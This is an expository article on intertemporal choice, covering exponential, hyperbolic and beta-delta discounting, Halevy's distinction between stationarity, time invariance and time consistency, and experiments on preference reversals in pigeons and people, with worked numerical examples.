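# Hyperbolic discounting, preference reversals and precommitment

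## Choosing between sooner and later rewards

Intertemporal choice is choice between outcomes that arrive at different times. Researchers mostly study it through a simple case, in which a person chooses between a smaller reward sooner and a larger reward later. Suppose the smaller-sooner reward is 60 on day 10 and the larger-later reward is 100 on day 15. On day 0, the person prefers to wait for the 100. When day 10 comes and the 60 is available immediately, some people with this preference still wait. Others take the 60, even though nothing has changed from what they expected on day 0.

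Such a switch is called a preference reversal. The best-known explanation is hyperbolic discounting, the idea that rewards lose value steeply over short delays and ever more slowly over long ones. The best-known remedy is precommitment, in which the person removes or penalises the tempting option before it becomes available.

Many ordinary plans involve choosing between sooner and later rewards. People resolve to save, eat less or stop smoking, and then have to keep to that resolution when the money, the cake or the cigarette is at hand. Deadlines work the same way. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) describes a researcher who agrees to referee a paper while the due date is far off and then puts the job off whenever she can. One can also ask whether an artificial agent with a distant aim would stay with it once something nearer was on offer.

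### Discounted utility

Before asking why some people switch, it helps to have an account of someone who doesn't. Economists have long used the discounted-utility model, which Paul Samuelson published in a five-page article of 1937, *A Note on Measurement of Utility*. The person in the model gives each period a utility (a number for how well off they are in it), multiplies that number by a weight that depends on how far away the period is, and adds up the results:

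U = D(0)·u₀ + D(1)·u₁ + D(2)·u₂ + …

Here u₀ is the utility of the present period, u₁ that of the next one, and so on. D is the discount function: the weight that the chooser gives to a reward as a function of the delay until it arrives. Samuelson made it exponential. In the step-by-step form that later economists prefer,

D(k) = 1/(1 + ρ)ᵏ = δᵏ

where ρ is the discount rate per period and δ, the discount factor, is just 1/(1 + ρ). Each further unit of delay cuts value by the same proportion.

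If δ = 0.95 per day, each day of waiting removes 5 per cent of a reward's remaining value. This example treats 60 and 100 as amounts of utility, which is a simplification, because money isn't utility and someone with savings can spend on a day when no money comes in. On day 0 the smaller-sooner reward is worth 60 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 35.9, and the larger-later reward is worth 100 × 0.95¹⁵, or about 46.3, so the person plans to wait. On day 10 the smaller reward is worth its full 60 and the larger one, now five days off, is worth 100 × 0.95⁵, or about 77.4, so the person still waits. Both values have grown by the same factor, so the larger-later reward is worth 29 per cent more on both days. That ratio depends only on the five-day gap between the rewards, not on how far off the pair is.

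Samuelson himself remarked that a person who discounts afresh from each new present will make the same spending decisions as one who settled everything at the start, as Fievet (2021) quotes in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*. But he had little faith in the model as psychology, and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of this kind. Fievet argues that his main aim was to measure utility, and that he modelled time as a step towards doing so. Economists adopted the model anyway. According to Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002), they liked its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound-interest formula, though nobody had shown by experiment that it was true. Earlier writers had listed many separate motives for caring less about the future, including the uncertainty of life, the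 pain of self-denial and a weak imagination for future wants. Samuelson's model combines all of these into a single number, ρ.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Someone who discounts exponentially keeps the plan, but the reason is easy to mistake. In *Time Consistency*, Yoram Halevy (2015) separates three properties that much of the earlier literature had conflated.

Stationarity means that, at a single moment of choice, adding the same delay to both rewards does not change which one the person prefers. Time invariance and time consistency both compare choices made at two different moments. Time invariance means that the preference stays the same if the moment of choice and both reward dates move by the same amount, so it depends on the delay before each reward rather than the calendar date. Time consistency means that the person's ranking of two rewards with fixed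 dates does not change as those dates approach. A failure of time consistency is called dynamic inconsistency.

For the 60 and the 100, each property comes down to a match between two judgements.

| Property | One judgement | The judgement that must match it |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | On day 0: 60 today, or 100 in five days? | On day 0: 60 on day 10, or 100 on day 15? |
| Time invariance | On day 0: 60 today, or 100 in five days? | On day 10: 60 today, or 100 in five days? |
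| Time consistency | On day 0: 60 on day 10, or 100 on day 15? | On day 10: 60 on day 10, or 100 on day 15? |

The table has six cells but only four different wordings. Two of those wordings describe the same choice, because on day 10 "today" is day 10 and "in five days" is day 15. That leaves three judgements, and each property requires a different pair of them to agree. So any two of the properties imply the third.

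Halevy proves that, for any amounts and dates, any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Suppose first that stationarity and time invariance hold, and that on day 0 a person prefers 100 on day 15 to 60 on day 10. By stationarity, they also prefer, on day 0, 100 in five days to 60 immediately. By time invariance, they will have that same preference on day 10, so they keep to the plan, which is time consistency. Suppose instead that time invariance and time consistency hold, and that on day 0 the person prefers 100 in five days to 60 immediately. By time invariance, they will have the same preference on day 10, so by time consistency they must already prefer the day-15 reward to the day-10 one on day 0, which is stationarity. Finally, suppose that stationarity and time consistency hold, and that on day 0 the person again prefers 100 in five days to 60 immediately.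 By stationarity, they also prefer, on day 0, 100 on day 15 to 60 on day 10, and by time consistency they still do on day 10, which is time invariance.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked when a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will go on confirming it. He assumed time invariance, meaning that the discount weight depends only on distance from the present, and found that the person confirms the plan only if the weight falls at a constant rate, as it does in exponential discounting. He called this the harmony case. In this case, someone deciding in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 gives the two years the same relative importance as they will in 1957, so they have no reason to revise the plan.

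Without time invariance, discounting at a constant rate does not prevent preference reversals. In a footnote, Frederick and colleagues describe a person who discounts exponentially at every moment, but at a rate that changes from one moment to the next. If δ is 0.95 on day 0, the person plans to wait for the 100, as before. If δ is 0.85 on day 10, the 100 is then worth only 100 × 0.85⁵, or about 44.4, so the person takes the 60. They abandon the plan even though their preferences are stationary on both days.

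People can also violate stationarity without changing their minds, which matters a good deal for interpreting experiments. Suppose that on day 0 someone chooses 60 today over 100 in five days, but also chooses 100 on day 15 over 60 on day 10. These answers violate stationarity, and researchers routinely call the pattern a (static) preference reversal. But because the person has ranked two different pairs of rewards at one point in time, Halevy finds "no inconsistency per se" in such answers, and Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Choice Over Time*, object to the word "reversal".

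What the person will do on day 10 is still open. If time invariance holds, the taste for 60 at once will be back on day 10 and the plan will fail. But perhaps they wanted 60 on day 0 because they had a bill to pay that week. By day 10 they have long since paid it, and they wait for the 100 exactly as they said they would. Time consistency holds in that case and time invariance fails. The answers on day 0 are the same in both stories, so no amount of questioning on day 0 about 60s and 100s will separate them. Frederick and colleagues remark on an "implicit belief" that people who give such answers would also switch if experimenters brought them back later. The belief needs time invariance to support it. (Frederick and colleagues' own name for the assumption is "stationary discounting", which is confusing, because it is not stationarity in Halevy's sense.)

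In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes someone who likes an occasional glass of wine, but not one every day. They had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so they want one today. They also know they will have one in nine days, so they do not want one in ten. These preferences violate stationarity, but they are consistent over time because the person still doesn't want the wine when day 10 comes. Schwarz uses the example against Halevy, who claims not to assume separability (that the worth of a reward on one date is independent of what the person gets on other dates). Schwarz argues that Halevy does assume it, because he defines time invariance by considering only the glass in question and ignoring the glasses before and after. If one compares whole histories, including the past, time invariance and time consistency together no longer imply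 stationarity.

The proof still seems sound, since it only matches judgements to one another. But the wine case undermines the natural reading of time invariance as "the person's tastes haven't changed", because the wine drinker's tastes have not changed and time invariance still fails by Halevy's definition. For the 60 and the 100, that reading works only if the person's circumstances around day 10 are much like those around day 0.

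None of this shows that a sensible person must follow stationarity. Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein, who used it as an axiom for exponential discounting in 1982, wrote that they knew of "no persuasive argument" for it as a psychological assumption. Time consistency has more appeal as an ideal, but Schwarz is not entirely convinced that rationality demands it. Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person at odds with himself over time, provided that he takes the expected conflict into account when he plans.

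### Impatience, news and foreseen changes of taste

Dynamic inconsistency is a change in how someone ranks two rewards with fixed dates when nothing has happened except that the dates have come closer. Several less problematic kinds of behaviour look much like it to an observer.

A person may take the 60 on day 10 instead of waiting for the 100 on day 15 simply because they are impatient. With a constant δ of 0.85, the 60 is worth about 11.8 on day 0 and the 100 about 8.7. On day 10, they are worth 60 and about 44.4, so the person prefers the 60 on both days. The same is true for anyone with a constant δ below about 0.903, and however steeply they discount, they never break a plan. Seeing someone take the 60 on day 10 is therefore no evidence of inconsistency unless one also knows what they preferred on day 0.

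The discount factor alone does not measure impatience. Manzini and Mariotti point out that, for choices between single dated rewards, almost any discount factor δ can describe the same preferences if the utilities are adjusted to match. For instance, squaring the numbers in the first calculation gives utilities of 3,600 and 10,000 and a daily factor of 0.9025. These produce the same choices as utilities of 60 and 100 with a factor of 0.95, although the discounting looks nearly twice as steep.

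News can also upset a plan. If the person learns on day 9 that whoever owes them the 100 is about to go bankrupt, taking the 60 is good sense. Ericson and Laibson deal with such cases by defining consistency over preferences that are conditional on the state of the world. Someone plans on Monday to exercise on Friday, twists an ankle on Thursday and stays at home. Had anyone asked on Monday what she would want to do on Friday with a twisted ankle, she would have said "stay at home", so her Monday and Friday preferences match. The comparison has to be between what she wanted for that state beforehand and what she wants once she is in it. (Strotz got the same effect by stipulation: he asked whether people would obey their plans even when all their expectations about future desires and means had come true.)

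Ericson and Laibson also count the available options as part of the state, including whether a tempting good is among them. A person's choices can therefore differ between day 0 and day 10 even though their preferences, in this conditional sense, are consistent throughout. This could happen if having to resist an immediately available 60 is unpleasant in itself, and the person knew on day 0 that it would be.

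A person may also foresee a change in their tastes. Strotz's example is champagne on his birthday, 26 September. He may give that glass a special weight because of the date or because of how far away the date is, and only a weight that depends on distance can make him change his plan. Suppose day 10 is the person's birthday and anything received then counts double. With δ back at 0.95, the 60 now counts as 120, which is worth about 71.8 on day 0, against 46.3 for the 100. On day 10 the values are 120 and 77.4. The birthday changes which reward the person prefers, but they prefer the same one on both days, so they keep to their plan.

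Strotz thought economists commonly overlooked this distinction because it makes no difference in a theory that holds the present date fixed. If asked only on day 0, the birthday person and the merely impatient one both say they will take the 60. Over the summer, the weight on the champagne stays the same if only the calendar date counts, but it will probably rise as 26 September gets near if distance in time counts.

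## Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discount functions

If the weight people give a reward depends on its delay, whether they follow through on a plan depends on how that weight declines as the delay grows. The hyperbolic function came from experiments on pigeons that were not originally about plans.

### From the matching law to Mazur's equation

Herrnstein (1961), in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency*, gave three hungry pigeons two keys to peck. Each key paid out grain at irregular intervals, independently of the other. Herrnstein varied the average interval on each key but kept the combined rate at one payout every 1.5 minutes. With averages of 2.25 and 4.5 minutes, for instance, the first key supplies two thirds of the food. He found that a key's share of a bird's pecks came close to its share of the food:

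B₁/(B₁ + B₂) = R₁/(R₁ + R₂)

where B counts pecks and R counts rewards. This is the matching law. The largest departure from it was only about 8 per cent, though the match depended on a detail of the set-up: a bird that changed keys could get no food for the next 1.5 seconds. Without that penalty, two birds that got about 66 per cent of their food from one key gave it only 50 and 56 per cent of their pecks.

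Chung and Herrnstein (1967), in *Choice and delay of reinforcement*, then made the two keys pay equally often and delayed the food after a successful peck. They reported that the share of pecks matched relative immediacy, defined as one divided by the delay, so a key with a 4-second delay should get twice as many pecks as one with an 8-second delay. (A later reanalysis disputed the match. The birds' preference for the shorter delay also grew with the absolute size of the delays, whereas on the simple rule only their ratio should count.)

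George Ainslie, then at Harvard, connected this work with human impulsiveness in *Specious Reward* (1975). He proposed applying the matching law to a single choice between a smaller-sooner and a larger-later reward, as he summarises in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (2012). This extended the law, because Herrnstein's birds divided their pecks between two continuing streams of food and never had to give one up for the other. If value is proportional to amount and inversely proportional to delay, then on day 0 the 60 on day 10 is worth 60/10 = 6 and the 100 on day 15 is worth 100/15, or about 6.7, so the person plans to wait. But the two rewards are equal in value when the smaller one is 7.5 days away, since 60/7.5 and 100/12.5 are both 8, and after that the smaller one is worth more.

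Amount divided by delay can't be quite right, because it makes any immediate reward infinitely valuable. A penny now would beat a fortune in an hour. The psychologist James Mazur proposed a version in 1987 that avoids this:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here V is the present value of a reward, A its amount, D the delay until it arrives, and k a constant that sets how steeply value falls. (This k is unrelated to the k that counted periods in Samuelson's formula.) Because of the added 1, V equals A at zero delay, and the ratio of two delays no longer determines the choice by itself. If k = 1, the shorter delay has an advantage of 1.67 to 1 when the delays are 2 and 4 seconds, and 1.89 to 1 when they are 8 and 16 seconds. Chung and Herrnstein's pigeons departed from the simple rule in the same direction.

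### Indifference points and the estimation of k

Mazur's evidence came from a procedure he called the adjusting-delay procedure. As *Local analysis of behaviour in the adjusting-delay task* describes it, the animal repeatedly chooses between one reward after a fixed delay and a second, typically larger, reward after a delay that changes with its choices. Choosing the second reward lengthens its next delay, and choosing the first shortens it. Eventually the adjusted delay settles around an indifference point, where the animal chooses the two options equally often.

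A set of these points can show which discount function the animal follows. Let S be the smaller amount, at delay x, and L the larger amount, at delay y. If Mazur's equation holds, indifference means that S/(1 + kx) = L/(1 + ky), which rearranges to

y = (L/S)·x + (L/S − 1)/k

If the experimenter lengthens the delay x and plots the matching values of y, a hyperbolic discounter's points lie on a straight line that starts above zero and has a slope of L/S, the ratio of the larger amount to the smaller. An exponential discounter's line has a slope of 1, because the larger reward is always worth the same extra wait. If value is simply amount divided by delay, the slope is again L/S but the line passes through the origin. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* uses these three patterns to identify how a simulated learner discounts.

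Suppose someone is indifferent between a reward of 60 now and one of 100 in 3⅓ days. In Mazur's equation, this gives k = 0.2 per day, so the person should also be indifferent between 60 in 10 days and 100 in 20 days. An exponential discounter who gave the same first answer would be indifferent between 60 in 10 days and 100 in 13⅓ days.

Mazur also checked whether the result depended on adjusting the delay. In one experiment in *Tradeoffs among delay, rate, and amount of reinforcement*, he adjusted the amount of food instead. Pigeons chose between this amount after half a second and three seconds' access to food after various longer delays. The effects of delay were similar to those he had found by adjusting the delay, where a hyperbolic equation described the indifference points well.

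A researcher who assumes Mazur's equation can calculate k from a single indifference point. In *Developmental telomere attrition predicts impulsive decision-making in adult starlings*, the birds chose between one food pellet after a delay of 1 and five pellets after an adjusting delay. The researchers averaged the adjusting delay over at least 972 trials for each bird and put the mean into the equation. With these amounts, the equation reduces to k = 4/(y − 5), where y is the mean adjusting delay. A bird with a mean delay of 25 would have a k of 0.2, and a bird with a mean delay of 9 would have a k of 1.

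With people, researchers can vary the amount instead. In *Assessing the utility of a novel cortical marker of delay discounting (C-DD)*, adolescents chose between $100 after a delay and a smaller immediate sum. The task raised or lowered the immediate sum according to their last answer. Seven delays, from six hours to five years, gave seven indifference points. The researchers estimated k from these points and took its logarithm because k was not normally distributed.

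Researchers can also test the shape of the curve by measuring several points. If $100 in 30 days is worth $50 now, the hyperbolic function gives 50 = 100/(1 + 30k), so k is 1/30, or about 0.033 per day. The delay at which a reward has lost half its value is 1/k. With the same k, $100 in 90 days is worth $25 now. An exponential curve through the first point gives $12.50, because value halves every 30 days.

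These calculations assume that utility is proportional to money. If the person's utility is instead the square root of the money, the first answer implies √50 = √100/(1 + 30k), so k is about 0.014, less than half the earlier figure. A high k may therefore partly reflect how little the person cares about the second $50. Manzini and Mariotti complain that researchers sometimes assume linear utility without saying so.

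### Where the curves cross

In the original plan with k = 0.2 per day, the 60 is ten days away on day 0 and worth 60/(1 + 2) = 20. The 100 is fifteen days away and worth 100/(1 + 3) = 25, so the person prefers to wait. On day 10, the 60 is worth its full 60, and the 100, still five days away, is worth 100/(1 + 1) = 50, so the person now prefers the 60.

Over those ten days the value of the smaller reward has tripled, while that of the larger one has only doubled. The smaller reward is always nearer, so it is always on a steeper part of the curve. Delaying a reward from today until tomorrow reduces its value by 16.7 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent from day 10 to day 11 and only 1 per cent from day 95 to day 96.

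To find the moment of the switch, let s be the number of days until the smaller reward and set the two values equal:

60/(1 + 0.2s) = 100/(1 + 0.2(s + 5))

The solution is s = 2.5. Two and a half days before the 60 arrives, both rewards are worth 40. Before then the person prefers the 100, and afterwards the 60. For any smaller amount S, larger amount L and gap of g days between them, the curves cross when the smaller reward is

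gS/(L − S) − 1/k

days away. Ainslie (1991) gives a small case that one can check against this: with k = 1 and a reward of 2 arriving three units of time after a reward of 1, the person is indifferent when the smaller reward is two units away.

For the rewards of 60 and 100, the formula gives 7.5 − 1/k. If k is below about 0.133, the result is negative, so the curves don't cross before day 10 and the person waits. Hyperbolic discounting therefore doesn't make everybody abandon every plan. However large k is, the curves never cross more than 7.5 days before the smaller reward, so on day 0, ten days before it, even a very impatient hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the 100.

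Exponential discount curves for the two rewards never cross. The ratio of their values, here (100/60)·δ⁵, depends only on the time between the rewards, as in the earlier calculation with δ = 0.95, so the reward that is worth more at the start is worth more throughout.

### Strotz's result and the calendar

Strotz had already shown that discount functions other than hyperbolas can produce preference reversals. He drew a discount curve that fell steeply over short delays and gently over long ones, as Ainslie noted in 1975, but did not commit to a formula.

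A short proof that only exponential discounting keeps every plan, if weights depend on delay alone, needs just two rewards. Write w(d) for the weight on a reward d days away, with w(0) = 1. Choose two amounts, S and L, so that the person is exactly indifferent when S is d days away and L is a further g days off:

S·w(d) = L·w(d + g)

If the ranking never changes as the dates approach, the tie must still hold on the day when S becomes available:

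S = L·w(g)

(If the tie broke, one could slightly raise the amount that loses on that day. The person would then start out preferring it and still reject it at the end, which is a genuine reversal.) Putting the second equation into the first and cancelling L gives

w(d + g) = w(d)·w(g)

If w(m + n) must equal w(m)·w(n) for all delays m and n, then w(2) is w(1)², w(3) is w(1)³, and the weight at n days is δⁿ, where δ is w(1). This is exponential discounting. Conversely, exponential weights always satisfy the rule because they fall by the same ratio each day. The hyperbola with k = 0.2 breaks the rule because w(10)·w(5) = 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, while w(15) = 1/4.

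The proof assumes time invariance, meaning that the same function w applies on both days. Someone who attaches weights to calendar dates does not satisfy this assumption. For example, a person might on day 0 give every date a weight of 1/(1 + 0.2 × its day number) and never revise the weights. On day 0 the two rewards are worth 20 and 25, as they are for the hyperbolic discounter. On day 10 the weights for days 10 and 15 are still 1/3 and 1/4, so the person still prefers the 100. If we rescale the values so that a reward on day 10 counts in full, they are 60 and 75, compared with 60 and 50 for the hyperbolic discounter.

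With any other list of weights fixed to dates, even one that rose or jumped about, the person would still be consistent, because comparing the 60 with the 100 would always mean comparing the same two numbers. Hyperbolic discounters are inconsistent because they restart the curve from the present each day.

### The generalised hyperbola

George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec proposed a broader family in 1992. In the form that Manzini and Mariotti give, the weight at delay t is

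w(t) = (1 + at)^(−b/a)

with a and b both positive. The number b is the discount rate at zero delay, and a governs how quickly the rate falls as the delay grows: at delay t it is b/(1 + at). If a equals b, the exponent is −1 and the formula is Mazur's with k = a. As a shrinks towards zero, the weight approaches e^(−bt), which is exponential discounting. The family therefore runs from the economists' curve to the pigeons' curve and beyond.

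The value of a also affects when a reversal happens. With a and b both 0.2, the curves cross 2.5 days before the smaller reward. If a is 0.05 and b is still 0.2, they cross about 16.7 days before it. On day 0 this person already prefers the 60, at about 11.9 against 10.7, and would have planned to wait only if the choice had come a week or more earlier. As a approaches zero, the crossing moves further back, and in the exponential limit it disappears. A mild departure from exponential discounting can thus produce a reversal that an experiment with short delays would miss.

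Psychologists use a similar formula. McKerchar, Green and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Four Models of Delay Discounting in Humans*, fitted four curves to the choices of 64 students between hypothetical sums of money. The curves were the exponential, Mazur's hyperbola, a version of the hyperbola that raises the whole denominator 1 + kD to a power, and a version that raises only the delay D to a power. The third is the Loewenstein–Prelec function, with k for a and the power for b/a. The last two curves reduce to Mazur's hyperbola when the power is 1, so they can always fit at least as well as it does, and a closer fit is weak evidence on its own.

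All of these curves keep much of the older model, since value is still the utility of a reward multiplied by a weight for its delay. Manzini and Mariotti explain, following Fishburn and Rubinstein, that for single dated rewards this product form doesn't require stationarity if a weaker condition holds. With k = 0.2, for example, 60 on day 10 ties with 100 on day 20, and 100 on day 5 ties with 150 on day 10. The condition then requires 60 on day 5 to tie with 150 on day 20, and it does, since both are worth 30. Manzini and Mariotti don't find this condition much more compelling than stationarity. But because so much of the theory survives, they regard a static preference reversal as a "soft" anomaly, far less disturbing to economics than, for example, cyclic preferences.

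### Beta-delta discounting

Economists mostly adopted something simpler than any hyperbola. According to Ericson and Laibson, Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak first used it in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs its own welfare against that of later ones. David Laibson applied it in the 1990s to a single person at different times. Total utility, seen from period t, is

U = uₜ + βδuₜ₊₁ + βδ²uₜ₊₂ + βδ³uₜ₊₃ + …

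Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is exponential discounting with an extra factor, β, on all delayed rewards. If β = 1, it reduces to exponential discounting. If β is below 1, the person has present bias. Delaying an immediate reward by one period multiplies its value by βδ, but each further period of delay multiplies it only by δ. The discount function then fails Strotz's test, because w(1)·w(1) is β²δ² while w(2) is βδ², and these are equal only if β = 1.

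Suppose β = 0.5, δ = 1 and each period is a day. On day 0 both rewards are in the future, so they are worth half their amounts, 30 and 50, and the person plans to wait for the 100. These values hold until day 10, when the 60 becomes immediate and is worth its full amount. The 100 is still in the future and worth 50, so the person takes the 60.

| Day of choice | Hyperbola (k = 0.2): 60 / 100 | Beta-delta (β = 0.5, δ = 1): 60 / 100 |
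|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 / 25 | 30 / 50 |
| 5 | 30 / 33.3 | 30 / 50 |
| 8 | 42.9 / 41.7 | 30 / 50 |
| 9 | 50 / 45.5 | 30 / 50 |
| 10 | 60 / 50 | 60 / 50 |

The two models predict the same preferences on day 0 and day 10 but differ in between. By day 8 the hyperbolic discounter already prefers the 60, though it is still two days away, while the beta-delta chooser prefers the 100 through day 9. Someone who wants to commit to the larger reward has to do so while they still prefer it, so the hyperbolic discounter must act by the middle of day 7, but the beta-delta chooser can wait until the evening of day 9.

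Questions asked in one sitting can also separate the models. On day 0, the hyperbolic discounter chooses 60 on day 2 (present value 42.9) over 100 on day 7 (41.7), but waits for the 100 when the dates are days 10 and 15. The beta-delta model can't produce this switch between two pairs of future rewards, because β multiplies both rewards in each pair and cancels out. A switch that appears only when the smaller reward is immediate would be less informative, since it fits both beta-delta discounting and a hyperbola with k only a little above 0.133.

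This contrast depends on what counts as immediate. Ericson and Laibson list "How soon is 'now'?" as an open question in the field. If the present lasted three days, a reward two days away would count as immediate, and the beta-delta chooser might take the 60 on day 2 as well.

Ainslie accepts that beta-delta discounting is easier to work with, but he doubts that it describes the mind. In his 2012 paper he discusses the popular idea that the jump in value comes from aroused appetite or emotion. If it does, the jump can happen whenever something arouses the person, which makes it unclear when the delay should be counted from. Samuel McClure and colleagues have since replaced the jump with a second, steeper exponential curve added to the first. This makes the change in value gradual, so a reversal can happen slightly before the reward is immediately available.

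Ainslie's main objection concerns long delays, where a hyperbola falls far more slowly than an exponential. He compares two discount curves for a reward of 10, both of which give it a value of 1 at a delay of ten time units. At forty units, its value is 0.001 on the exponential and 0.27 on the hyperbola. Adding β doesn't slow the exponential's decline, because it lowers every future value by the same proportion. A steep beta-delta discounter therefore has almost no interest in distant rewards, while an equally steep hyperbolic discounter still has some, and Ainslie builds his theory of self-control on that remaining interest.

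## Do people's preferences reverse?

In theory, a hyperbolic or beta-delta discounter will abandon a plan to wait for a larger, later reward, for some combinations of amounts and dates. Researchers have tested for this switch in two ways. The quicker way is to ask someone about near and distant rewards in a single sitting and compare the answers. The slower way is to record a person's plan and ask the same person again when the dates are closer.

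### Questions asked in one sitting

In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, Kirby and Herrnstein (1995) offered 36 people choices between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one. As the delays to both rewards shrank, 34 people switched from the larger reward to the smaller. Green, Fristoe and Myerson had reported reversals in people in 1994, and Rachlin and Green had found them in pigeons in 1972.

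A rate of 34 in 36 is unusually high. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, cite a study by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin in which about 47 per cent of people gave inconsistent answers to hypothetical questions about money. Only around 60 per cent of those leaned towards the present, or 28 per cent of the whole sample. The design probably accounts for some of the gap. With the 60 and the 100, a person whose k is 0.2 per day prefers the 100 until two and a half days before the 60 arrives. An experimenter who asks about the 60 at ten days and again at three days will therefore see no reversal, while one who tries many delays will eventually catch it. (Trying many delays also gives a careless answer more chances to pass for a reversal.)

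A static reversal rules out a single constant discount rate for both rewards, but not exponential discounting altogether, because people often discount small sums more steeply than large ones. Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill (2022) point out in *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone* that this difference, which psychologists call the magnitude effect, lets exponential curves cross. Suppose that with each day of delay a reward of 60 keeps 88 per cent of its value and a reward of 100 keeps 90 per cent. When the rewards are 10 and 15 days away, they are worth about 16.7 and 20.6, so the person waits for the 100. When the 60 is immediate and the 100 is five days away, they are worth 60 and about 59, so the person takes the 60.

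Kirby and Herrnstein concluded only that the stationarity axiom is a poor model of human choice. Their data are good evidence for that, but not that people break their plans, because that inference also depends on time invariance.

### Returning to the same people

In the best-known test over time, in 1998, Read and van Leeuwen had people choose a snack to receive a week later, then gave them a surprise chance to change it when the week was up. *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) reports that about half the choices made in advance were for a healthy snack, compared with about 20 per cent on the day. Switches to the unhealthy snack were far more common than switches to the healthy one.

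These people departed from their plan in the direction that present bias predicts. But they also knew more on the day than they had a week before, such as how hungry they were. Strack and Taubinsky show how much this could matter. Suppose a person has a 20 per cent chance of having overeaten by the day, in which case they will prefer the healthy snack by 5 units of utility. Otherwise they will prefer the unhealthy snack by 1 unit. A week ahead, the healthy snack has an expected advantage of 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so the person orders it. On the day, they want to switch to the unhealthy snack 80 per cent of the time. In a population of such people, healthy choices would fall from 100 per cent to 20 per cent, a bigger fall than the real one, and none of them would be inconsistent over time.

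The example is contrived, since it needs a rare but very strong craving for healthy food, but the general result behind it is harder to dismiss. Strack and Taubinsky consider options along a single scale, where each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. If researchers observe the whole earlier ranking, the only pattern that rules out consistent preferences with changing tastes is one in which people prefer option A to option B beforehand and then prefer B to A every time, and real data don't show that pattern. Other research also gives some independent reason to take changing states seriously. Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2014), in *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, reviewed research on unhealthy choices and concluded that cues in the environment or changes in motivation often trigger the ones that go against people's intentions.

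*Prepared to wait?* (The Psychologist, 2012) describes two studies in which Read, Frederick and Airoldi tested whether people's choices change as payment dates approach. In the first, they emailed 128 participants on four successive Tuesdays. The first email asked, among other things, whether participants would rather have £22 in three weeks or £23 in four. The later emails repeated the choices with the delays updated, so by the fourth Tuesday the £22 was available immediately. Participants did not become more inclined to take the smaller sum as it got closer, and those who changed their minds were as likely to become more patient as less patient. In the second study, 201 Americans chose between $20 in three weeks and $21 in five, then chose again three weeks later. Slightly fewer took the $20 when it was available immediately.

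The researchers regarded this as a failure of hyperbolic discounting, but it was hardly a test of Mazur's equation. If utility is proportional to money, the curves for £22 and for £23 a week later cross 22 − 1/k weeks before the smaller payment, with k measured per week. A participant would switch during the three weeks only if k lay between about 0.045 and 0.053. Anyone with a higher k would always take the £22, and anyone with a lower k would always wait for the £23. The range was even narrower in the second study, from 0.025 to 0.027.

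The results are much stronger evidence against beta-delta discounting of money. If β is 0.9, £23 in a week is worth at most £20.70 today, so everyone who had planned to wait for it should have switched to the immediate £22. A β of 0.9 or below can't have been common among these participants.

### Halevy's three measurements

Halevy designed an experiment to measure stationarity, time invariance and time consistency in the same people. His subjects were economics students who already attended weekly tutorials, so they could collect most payments without a special trip. Each student worked down a list of choices between $100 on one date and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later. The line at which they switched to the later payment shows how much extra they wanted for waiting a week.

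On the first day, the students completed one list for today against next week and another for week 4 against week 5. They completed the second list again in week 4, without seeing their earlier answers. A student's answers are stationary if the two first-day lists have the same switching point, time invariant if the two lists with an immediate payment do, and time consistent if the two lists for weeks 4 and 5 do. Since any two of these properties imply the third, only five patterns are possible.

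| Which properties the answers satisfy | Students (of 117) |
|---|---|
| All three | 41 |
| Time invariance only | 12 |
| Stationarity only | 25 |
| Time consistency only | 15 |
| None | 24 |

Stationarity was violated by 51 students, time invariance by 64 and time consistency by 61. The usual account of hyperbolic discounting describes people whose tastes are the same in week 4 as on the first day but who are less patient when a payment is immediate. Such people would be in the second row, which had only 12 students. Only 3 of those were less patient about immediate payments, and the other 9 were more patient.

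The first-day answers alone would have misclassified 40 students: 25 who looked consistent but later changed, and 15 who looked inconsistent but kept to their plan. The first-day answers were still somewhat informative, since 71 per cent of the students who violated stationarity later changed their switching point, compared with 38 per cent of those who satisfied it.

Some of these changes are surely noise. The lists go up in steps of $1, and a student who switches just one line lower in week 4 counts as inconsistent. When Halevy allows a difference of one line, the number of inconsistent students falls from 61 to 47. Noise should make people more patient about as often as it makes them less patient. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 37 became less patient, which is not significantly more than half. In a second experiment with 59 students, 34 were inconsistent and 22 of those became less patient.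 The combined total is 59 of 95, and if both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about one time in forty. So the students probably had some present bias, but it was mild.

Even this may largely reflect a need for cash. Twenty-five students in the main experiment took the immediate $100 on every line of at least one list, and they account for 18 of the 37 who became less patient. Without them, slightly under half of the inconsistent students (19 of 41) became less patient. Excluding them might remove the people with the strongest present bias, since someone with a β of 0.9 would value even $110 next week at only $99 today and so take the $100 on every line. But such a person should do this both on the first day and in week 4, and 21 of the 25 did it on only one of the two occasions, so a temporary shortage of money seems a better explanation.

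### Money, work and convex time budgets

Money is an awkward reward for testing these theories, because people needn't spend a payment on the day they receive it. Someone who can borrow at 10 per cent a year and save at 2 per cent should accept a return of 20 per cent for waiting, however impatient they are, and borrow if they want to spend something today. If the return is only 1 per cent, they should take the money now and save it. Their choices can reveal their impatience only when the return is between their saving and borrowing rates. People may also prefer an immediate payment because they doubt that the experimenter will pay them later or expect trouble collecting the money, neither of which has anything to do with discounting.

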